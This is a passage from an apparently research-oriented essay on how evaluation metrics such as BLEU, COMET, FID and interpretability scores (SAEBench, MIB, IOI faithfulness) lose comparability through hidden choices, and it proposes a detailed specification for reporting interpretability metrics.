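| common tokenizer, compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| WMT's own tokenization | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| rare words replaced by a placeholder | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |

The first three rows are all ordinary choices, yet their scores differ by up to 1.8 points, and by about 1 point on average over 12 language pairs, which is more than the improvement reported in many papers. No fixed correction could convert one score into another, because WMT's tokenization raises the German score by 1.8 points but lowers the Russian one by 1.3. The last row shows the effect of an easy mistake. Replacing every rare word with the same placeholder makes wrong rare words count as matches.

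Authors could have described their preparation but often didn't. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't determine the exact method in four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

### sacreBLEU and its settings string

Post's solution was sacreBLEU, a program that takes plain translated text, downloads the reference translation and tokenizes both texts itself. Researchers never handle the reference, so they can't prepare it differently. The program then prints a short string of settings to copy into the paper.

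One of Post's examples starts with `BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de`. The table explains its fields in order.

| Field | Meaning | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| `c.mixed` | capital letters count | ignoring them adds 1.2 points in the German-to-English test |
| `l.en-de` | English to German | scores differ between languages |
| `#.1` | one reference | a second reference raised one Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25 |
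| `s.exp` | exponential smoothing | handles run lengths with no matches |
| `t.wmt14` | test set from 2014 | two versions exist, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences |
| `tok.13a` | WMT's tokenization | see the table above |
| `v.1.2.10` | version of sacreBLEU | later versions may calculate differently |

The string is still in use. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) prints one for version 2.5.1 with much the same fields, but that string has no field for the test set or the languages. Two papers could therefore print identical strings for scores on different texts.

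### Did researchers use it?

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that sacreBLEU was gaining users but was still far from standard. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, and these comparisons didn't always use sacreBLEU. Some authors compared sacreBLEU scores with those of other programs, and many left out the version string.

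An older scoring script gives some idea of how well a written warning works. From October 2017, it displayed a warning that its scores depended on the user's tokenizer and were unlikely to be reproducible from a paper. Marie and colleagues report that researchers continued to compare such scores in their papers.

Later figures are better. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) found that 183 (54%) of the 341 papers reporting BLEU at two leading conferences from 2020 to 2023 referred to sacreBLEU. This count doesn't show how many papers printed sacreBLEU's version string. In 122 of the papers, they couldn't tell how the sentences were combined into one score.

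According to Post, researchers working on parsing (the analysis of sentence structure) settled early on one scoring program, with a settings file for awkward cases such as punctuation, and could compare scores across papers for almost thirty years.

### The same problem with other metrics

Many competing programs computed ROUGE, a related score for summaries. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Grusky reviewed more than 2,000 papers that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to recompute their results. Many also relied on packages whose errors produced wrong scores.

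Image generation had a less visible problem. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) runs real and generated images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are, so a lower score is better. The network takes images 299 pixels wide, so larger ones have to be shrunk first. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black and white. A program that halves the row by keeping every second pixel could make it entirely black, while one that averages neighbouring pixels would make it grey.

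Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two common programs for computing Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) averaged over the same small area however much an image had to shrink, which turned details such as hair into noise. The programs also gave the network different inputs for the same picture. When the training images were compressed JPEG files, saving the generated images as JPEGs could improve FID a great deal without any change to the generator. Parmar and colleagues released a corrected program, clean-fid. Authors who described their method carefully would probably have missed the resizing problem, because it came from a default setting inside a library.

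The closest parallel to an automated interpretability score is COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. Its users all run much the same software, but in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) still got different scores for the same translations from the same COMET model.

| Software version | English to German | English to Chinese |
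|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | 0.796 | 0.911 |
| 2.2.2 | 0.837 | 0.862 |

Users with an old release of Python got version 1.1.2 of the translation metric COMET even when they asked for the latest version. Compressing COMET's model to 8-bit numbers raised a Chinese-to-English score from 0.799 to 0.872, but reduced the share of system pairs that it ranked in the same order as people did from 72% to 48%. At least 12% of the 417 papers that Zouhar and colleagues checked didn't identify the COMET model used. Their remedy is a small program that prints a string with the versions of Python and COMET, the number format and the model.

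EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a shared program for testing language models. Each test has a version number, which the maintainers raise when a change would affect scores, and users can save every prompt and response. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, including the maintainers, advise researchers to share their exact prompts and code, publish the model's outputs, and avoid copying scores from other implementations. Small differences in a prompt can change a result even when two teams use a test with the same name.

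### What the interpretability suites fix

Three shared programs cover much of the work on SAEs and circuits, but they standardize different things.

| Program | What the code fixes | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | eight metrics, with their texts and procedures | the SAEs to compare, their sparsity, and which settings to emphasize |
| MIB, circuit track | tasks, test sentences, replacement inputs and formulas | the method for finding circuits |
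| AutoCircuit | how each kind of ablation works | which kind of ablation to use, and on what |

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench so that a single script could run all eight metrics in one to two hours per SAE. They also required the metrics to be deterministic, but Chanin got different scores by changing the seeds, so this can hold only when the seeds are fixed. Users can also still choose which scores to report. The SCR and TPP tests each produce six scores, for ablations of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, but another team could emphasize whichever number favours its own SAE.

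A familiar metric name may also refer to a new test. Feature absorption is a fault in which a latent for a general property, such as words that start with S, stays off for certain words because other latents activate on those words instead. SAEBench extends an earlier measure of this fault to detect partial absorption, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. RAVEL scores also differ between benchmarks. SAEBench's averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, while MIB's is how often the model's answer after an edit matches the one a simple causal model predicts.

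AutoCircuit, the library released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, offers fast, tested code for many of the ablations the paper compares, which should reduce programming errors. But users choose which ablation to run, so two papers that both use AutoCircuit could still measure different things.

### How MIB scores circuits

Mueller and colleagues start from this definition of faithfulness:

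*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the logit difference between the right answer to the test sentence and the right answer to its altered partner, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 1 if its logit difference matches the full model's.

Their benchmark scores methods instead of individual circuits. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The benchmark plots *f* against size and computes two scores from the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

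This removes an arbitrary choice, because no researcher has to defend a particular cutoff for which edges to keep. It also gives large circuits most of the weight. Seven of the ten sizes are 10% of the edges or less, but together they cover only about a tenth of the area. Suppose a method's circuits score 0 at every size up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% upward. Its CMD would be

0.049 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07

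A random choice of edges scores 0.75 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The formula gives this score if random circuits achieve nothing until they contain half the edges and then improve steadily to 1. The invented method would look excellent by comparison, but it is useless for finding circuits small enough for people to study by hand. Readers who care about small circuits need the individual values of *f* as well as the area.

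To compare circuits made of different parts, Mueller and colleagues count a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a proportional share of those edges. Including a whole component can therefore add many edges to a circuit's measured size. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast method for estimating effects had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.36 when it selected components.

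The choice of replacement activations affects which methods do well. MIB tests every circuit with activations from an altered sentence. The table compares two kinds of replacement used in circuit searches with the same edge-selecting method. The last column shows scores on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, with 1 meaning the method ranked every true edge above every false one.

| Replacement used in the search | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
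|---|---|---|
| from the altered sentence | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| mean | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Searching with the same replacements as the test gave a far better CMD but was slightly worse at finding the known circuit. Measuring each edge's effect exactly gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, while random edges scored 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method. Results from one artificial model are also limited evidence, but a method can evidently do well on CMD partly because it matches the benchmark's definition of the task.

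MIB also has a private test set, whose IOI sentences use names and objects absent from the public data. Researchers upload their circuits and the benchmark's operators run the test, so users can't alter the scoring code or fit their circuits to the answers. Nobody seems to have counted how many later papers run MIB or SAEBench unmodified for scores reported outside the leaderboard. A paper may also run a later version of a test, such as sae-probes instead of SAEBench's default sparse probing.

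### Shared code can spread mistakes

A flaw in a shared program affects everyone who uses it. In an audit, Chanin judged SCR and TPP unfit as measures of SAE quality, so every SAEBench comparison that relied on them is now doubtful. If each team had written its own tests, the flaws might have been less widespread, but the scores would have been harder to compare.

Researchers can also adopt a default without knowing that there was a choice. sacreBLEU normally adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, which gives long sentences more weight. The alternative is to score each sentence separately and average the scores, a choice similar to the one between the two ways of averaging circuit scores. Cavalin and colleagues found that the sentence average agreed far better with human ratings of translation systems, with a correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.43. They had detailed ratings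 for only three language pairs, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Only one of the 341 papers used the sentence average, and only six reported using the default.

Shared metrics can become targets too. Zouhar and colleagues describe a 2024 speech translation system that used COMET to choose among its possible outputs. It scored highest on COMET in its English-to-German contest, but human judges ranked it third. MIB's private test set would not prevent this, because a method can exploit a formula without seeing the test sentences.

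Standardizing a metric doesn't make it a good one. Four years after sacreBLEU made BLEU scores easier to compare, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), subtitled "Stop Using BLEU," recommended neural metrics such as COMET instead.

Despite these objections, a flaw in shared software needs to be found only once, and a single correction can then reach every user. Chanin could test SAEBench's metrics for all its users, whereas auditing fifty private scripts would have required fifty investigations. A correction improves future scores automatically but doesn't change those already published. Readers need the version number to know which scores a flaw affects, and the raw outputs to recalculate them.

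Hidden choices are harder to correct because they may not be errors. MIB's altered sentences partly define the task, so changing them in a new version would change what MIB measures.

### A settings string for an interpretability score

Interpretability software could print a string like sacreBLEU's. The following is an invented illustration for a circuit score, and no existing program produces it:

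```
faithfulness|model:gpt2@a41c|task:ioi-test-2|n:1000
|circuit:7be2|unit:edge|pos:all|replace:paired
|change:outside|score:logitdiff|avg:means-first
|zero:all-ablated|prec:fp32|version:0.3.1
```

| Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `model`, `task`, `n` | exact model revision, test set, and number of sentences scored |
| `circuit` | fingerprint of the file that lists the circuit |
| `unit`, `pos` | the test ablates edges, at all token positions |
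| `replace`, `change` | activations from each sentence's fixed partner replace everything outside the circuit |
| `score`, `avg` | logit difference, averaged over sentences before dividing |
| `zero` | a score of 0 means no better than the fully ablated model |
| `prec`, `version` | number format and software version |

The program should fill in the fields from what it actually ran, which would have exposed the error in the acronym project. An SAE score would need different fields, such as the excluded tokens and the ablation used to compute loss recovered.

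The string has to be short enough to print under a table, so it can only point to the circuit, the sentences and the code, which still have to be available somewhere. A version number would be misleading if a team had edited the program, so the software could compare its own files with the official release and add a field such as `modified:yes` when they differ.

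## What would a complete metric specification contain?

A settings string can only point to a fuller record, and interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what that record should include. Several groups have proposed guidelines, but most concern which tests to run or how to word a claim. Few list the details another team would need to recompute a score.

### Proposals from interpretability researchers

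Lan and colleagues want a standard to develop on the shared platform they propose for replications and negative results, rather than setting one themselves. A researcher would post a guideline there, such as "run this test on every circuit", and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. The guidelines would stay open to revision, and this continuous reviewing would complement peer review.

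Barez and colleagues include a two-sentence reporting standard among their examples of possible guidelines. Researchers would report the intervention, its settings, any thresholds, the datasets and the code in a structured format that lets an auditor recompute the same statistics. Barez and colleagues describe this work as largely conceptual, which seems fair given how short the standard is.

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors fix the checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code version and test set, and they reproduce the study's main plots. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". That probability can rise without any change in the model's preference for "urgent" over "not urgent", for instance if both labels gain probability from other tokens. When the auditors switch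 to the logit difference, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. Reproducing the plots could not have revealed this, so a specification should include the metric's formula and the reason for choosing it.

Barez and colleagues' framework covers whether importance scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, how stable the explanation is, whether its components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. The framework is more useful for planning a study than for recording one. For example, its formula for loss recovered allows ablation with zeros, a mean or random noise, so two teams could follow it and get different scores.

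In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) come closest to providing a list of fields. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The lists had an average overlap of 0.666, about the value for two lists that share eight heads.

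However, many heads had tied scores, and the code broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They recommend reporting which graph the circuit comes from, the extraction rule and cutoff, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, a random baseline, and whether the comparison is between heads or connections. They also recommend stating how the graph represents attention inputs and which control tests limit the interpretation.

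### Should papers list their causal assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists normally do. For example, when a model fails after researchers ablate a head, concluding that the head causes the behaviour requires assumptions, such as that the ablation didn't disrupt some other pathway.

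Under their proposal, the abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text would have a numbered list of assumptions with the evidence for each. Authors would test each core assumption, estimate what happens if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

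Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three others did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

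They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. But these coders saw only the title, abstract and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. The larger audit therefore adds little evidence for this finding.

The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same label for how far papers disclosed their assumptions in 57% of cases, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on this question and between 0.43 and 0.56 on the other three. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that treated a score as causal support, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They argue that the weak agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

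For the IOI paper, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the intervention doesn't activate parallel circuits, and logit difference captures the behaviour. Their claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways is too harsh, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and tested whether their circuit was complete. A numbered list would still have helped readers by putting the assumption about parallel circuits next to the evidence against it.

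### A list of fields

The specification below combines these proposals with the details from earlier sections that affect scores. The example values are for an invented test of a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

These fields define the question:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | what the score should support | these heads are enough for the task, though other sets may be too |
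| Site | the exact activations read or changed | output of each attention head, layers counted from 0 |
| Intervention | what changes, where, and to what value | heads outside the circuit, at all tokens, take their values from a paired sentence |
| Task | the behaviour and what counts as success | prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject |
| Formula | how per-example values become one score, and why | circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's, because the claim is about choosing between two verbs |

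These are needed to recompute the score:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | the exact weights of every model involved | Pythia-160M, final checkpoint, with a hash of the file |
| Normalization | any rescaling by the library or the researchers | gains not folded into the weights, no other rescaling |
| Tokens | special tokens, and which tokens count | no BOS; score read at the last token; answers include the leading space |
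| Data | the examples and how the researchers chose them | file of 1,000 sentences from 10 templates |
| Software | code version, number format, hardware | tagged release, float32, one GPU, batches of 50 |
| Seeds | what each seed controls, and how many | 5 seeds for drawing sentences; no training |

Readers need these to interpret it:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | candidates tried, cutoff, tie-breaking | 12 cutoffs tried on separate sentences; ties broken at random |
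| Baselines | how the researchers built them, and their scores | 100 random sets with as many heads in each layer, mean 0.11 |
| Interval | likely error, and the tolerance for a re-run | 0.80, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.88 over templates; re-run within 0.01 |
| Raw outputs | where to find the per-example values | one row per sentence, with both logits for the circuit and the full model |
| Known failures | where the result breaks down | 0.40 when another noun separates subject and verb |

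The claim comes first because readers can't judge the other choices without it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how researchers often imply that they have found *the* circuit behind a behaviour when they have found one of several possible circuits. The word "enough" in the example avoids that implication.

The specification has a separate field for the search because a final list of attention heads doesn't show how many alternatives the researchers rejected. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that automated methods often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses along the way, so a single estimate from a fixed sample can be misleading.

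The interval field needs two numbers, one for variation across templates and one for reproductions that use the same sentences. In the example, new templates might plausibly move the score by 0.08 or 0.09, but another team using the same sentences should get within 0.01 of the original score. A team that used the wider range to judge a reproduction could easily miss an error in its code.

### The record for the IOI circuit

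The next table applies this list to the 87% faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues published. "Stated" means the information appears beside the score or where the paper defines the task, ablation and circuit. "Left to the code" means readers would have to look for it in the repository released with the paper.

| Field | What the paper provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 26 heads do most of the task | stated |
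| Site | head outputs at particular token positions; MLPs, layer norms and embeddings unchanged | stated |
| Intervention | everything else takes its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, computed per template | partly stated |
| Task | complete the sentence with the indirect object | stated |
| Formula | circuit's mean logit difference as a share of the full model's | stated |
| Revision | "GPT-2 small", with no file or revision | partly stated |
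| Normalization | layer norms unchanged, but no loading options | partly stated |
| Tokens | single-token names, but nothing on BOS | partly stated |
| Data | 15 templates with random names, places and items, but not the exact sentences | partly stated |
| Software | repository address without a version | partly stated |
| Seeds | none | left to the code |
| Search | traced back from the output by each head's effect, with no numerical cutoff | partly stated |
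| Baselines | a cruder circuit | stated |
| Interval | none beside the 87% | absent |
| Raw outputs | code to regenerate them | left to the code |
| Known failures | fails the hardest completeness tests; role of MLPs unresolved | stated |

The paper defines its question well but leaves all six fields needed for recomputation incomplete. The released code may fill most of these gaps if it still runs and readers can identify the right version.

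The site entry matters because the score depends on which components are left intact. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% was therefore measured on 26 heads with every MLP intact. A team that took "a circuit of 26 heads" literally and ablated the MLPs too would probably get a score near zero.

The main detail missing from the intervention field is the number of sentences used to compute each mean, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found to affect the score. Recording the claim and intervention side by side would also make it easier to see that the paper describes a circuit of connections but tests whole heads.

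Without an interval or a tolerance, a team that got 84% could not tell whether it had reproduced the result.

### The record for a Gemma SAE

An SAE record needs the same fields, but some entries are quite different. The following sketch is for the automated interpretability score of 0.839 that Chanin measured with SAEBench on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | short descriptions predict where this SAE's latents are active |
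| Site | residual stream leaving layer 12, counted from 0; the SAE's full file name, dictionary size and L0 |
| Intervention | none, because the test only reads activations |
| Task and formula | a judge picks which of 14 passages activate a latent; share correct, averaged over 1,000 latents |
| Revision | Gemma, the SAE, and the dated version of GPT-4o-mini |
| Normalization | whether the SAE expects raw or rescaled activations |
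| Tokens and data | BOS, EOS and padding excluded; source and length of the passages |
| Software and seeds | SAEBench version and prompts; five evaluation seeds, one trained SAE |
| Search | how the 1,000 latents were drawn, and how many were too rare to test |
| Baselines | about 0.71 for a judge that rejects every passage; the score of an SAE trained on a random network |
| Interval | standard deviation of 0.004 between evaluation runs |
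| Raw outputs | passages, descriptions, and the judge's replies in full |
| Known failures | whether scores for individual latents are stable |

The judge belongs under "revision" because replacing it changes the measurement, even though Gemma and the SAE stay the same.

Loss recovered for the same SAE would need a separate record. Its intervention field would specify the ablation that sets the zero point, and its raw outputs would be the per-token losses. If both scores appeared under one general description of the SAE, readers could easily assume they came from the same texts and tokens.

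### A short version for small projects

A student or small team could reasonably keep ten fields: claim, site, intervention, formula, revision, tokens, data, search, baselines (one is enough) and raw outputs. Leaving out the other six fields saves work, but each omission has a risk.

| Omitted field | Risk |
|---|---|
| Task | readers may mistake a narrow test for a general ability |
| Normalization | another team may give an SAE inputs of the wrong size, or steer too strongly |
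| Software | a library update may change which activation the code reads |
| Seeds | a lucky run may look typical |
| Interval | a small difference may look real |
| Known failures | other teams may build on the result where it doesn't hold |

Raw outputs reduce some of these risks, because readers can estimate the sampling error from them, though not the variation between training runs.

The short version suits a first report on one circuit or probe. Studies of SAEs or steering should keep the normalization field, and anyone who claims that one method beats another should keep the seeds and the interval. A result that supports a decision about deploying a model needs the full record.

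### Objections to a shared standard

A specification only requires researchers to record what they did. A team that trained one SAE can write "one seed" and publish, and software can fill in the versions, seeds and raw outputs automatically. The most practical objection is cost, since Barez and colleagues warn that full evaluation under their framework could be too expensive for large studies, and the human studies it includes are slow. But most of the expense comes from extra experiments, which a specification does not require.

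Reviewers may treat entries such as "one seed" or "no random baseline" as reasons to reject a paper. Small teams would then have to run the missing experiments or leave those entries vague. Venues could reduce this pressure by judging exploratory work on whether its claims match what the specification records.

Another objection is that the field is too young or moves too fast for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last, and that early drafts would expose disagreements while they are still manageable. They also want guidelines to cover only minimum requirements. That seems right for a list of details to report, which can require researchers to name their ablation method without requiring them to use mean ablation. Fixed passing thresholds are harder to defend, since Barez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have no theoretical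 basis.

The standard should have version numbers and allow extra fields, because new methods can make a fixed list of fields outdated. For example, some recent methods train a second language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that the second model often seems to reconstruct the input text and infer the answer from that. A record for such a method would need to include the second model's training data and a test for this shortcut, neither of which has an obvious place in the tables above.

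The hardest objection to answer is that a complete form can make weak research look rigorous. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist, and their heart attack example shows how this could happen. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate assumptions, and want reviewers to distinguish them from substantive ones.

Better wording won't prevent this, but not publishing a completeness score would help, since the score would rank a paper with 16 filled fields and a poor metric above one with 12 filled fields and a good metric. Reviewers could also start with the claim and ask what result would have counted against it. If the authors can't name one, complete records of seeds and software won't make up for that.

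### Who could enforce it?

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their disclosure rules to existing submission checklists. Conferences can reach many authors at once, but evidence from earlier checklists suggests that authors would fill in the form without necessarily making their work easier to repeat. Conferences also have no control over blog posts, where several of the replications described above appeared.

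Benchmark maintainers have more direct control. MIB's operators already run uploaded circuits on a private test set, so they could reject uploads that lack a tie-breaking rule and generate many of the other fields themselves. However, they can only enforce requirements for leaderboard submissions, and a new kind of metric has no benchmark maintainers to enforce them.

Automated checkers could cover work outside both. Lan and colleagues propose a standard with three layers: rules that people debate, a fixed format for recording results, and software that checks records against the format. They also built a simple checker, in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed eight points and failed the two on repeated seeds and ties between components during pruning.

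A checker would be more reliable if it started with the files, because one that reads only text can't detect made-up experiments. It could confirm that every required field has an entry, compare the data with its hash, and recompute the score from the raw outputs. None of these steps requires running the model, so a conference or benchmark could apply them to every submission. They would catch a wrong average or a score based on 20 examples instead of the full dataset, but not activations from the wrong layer. To catch those, someone would have to re-run the model, perhaps for a random sample of papers.

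Regulators might eventually rely on such records too. Lan and colleagues hope their guidelines will inform regulation, but acknowledge that nobody has settled who would govern the guidelines or how to enforce them without discouraging new methods. They also expect exhaustive testing of the largest models to be prohibitively expensive.
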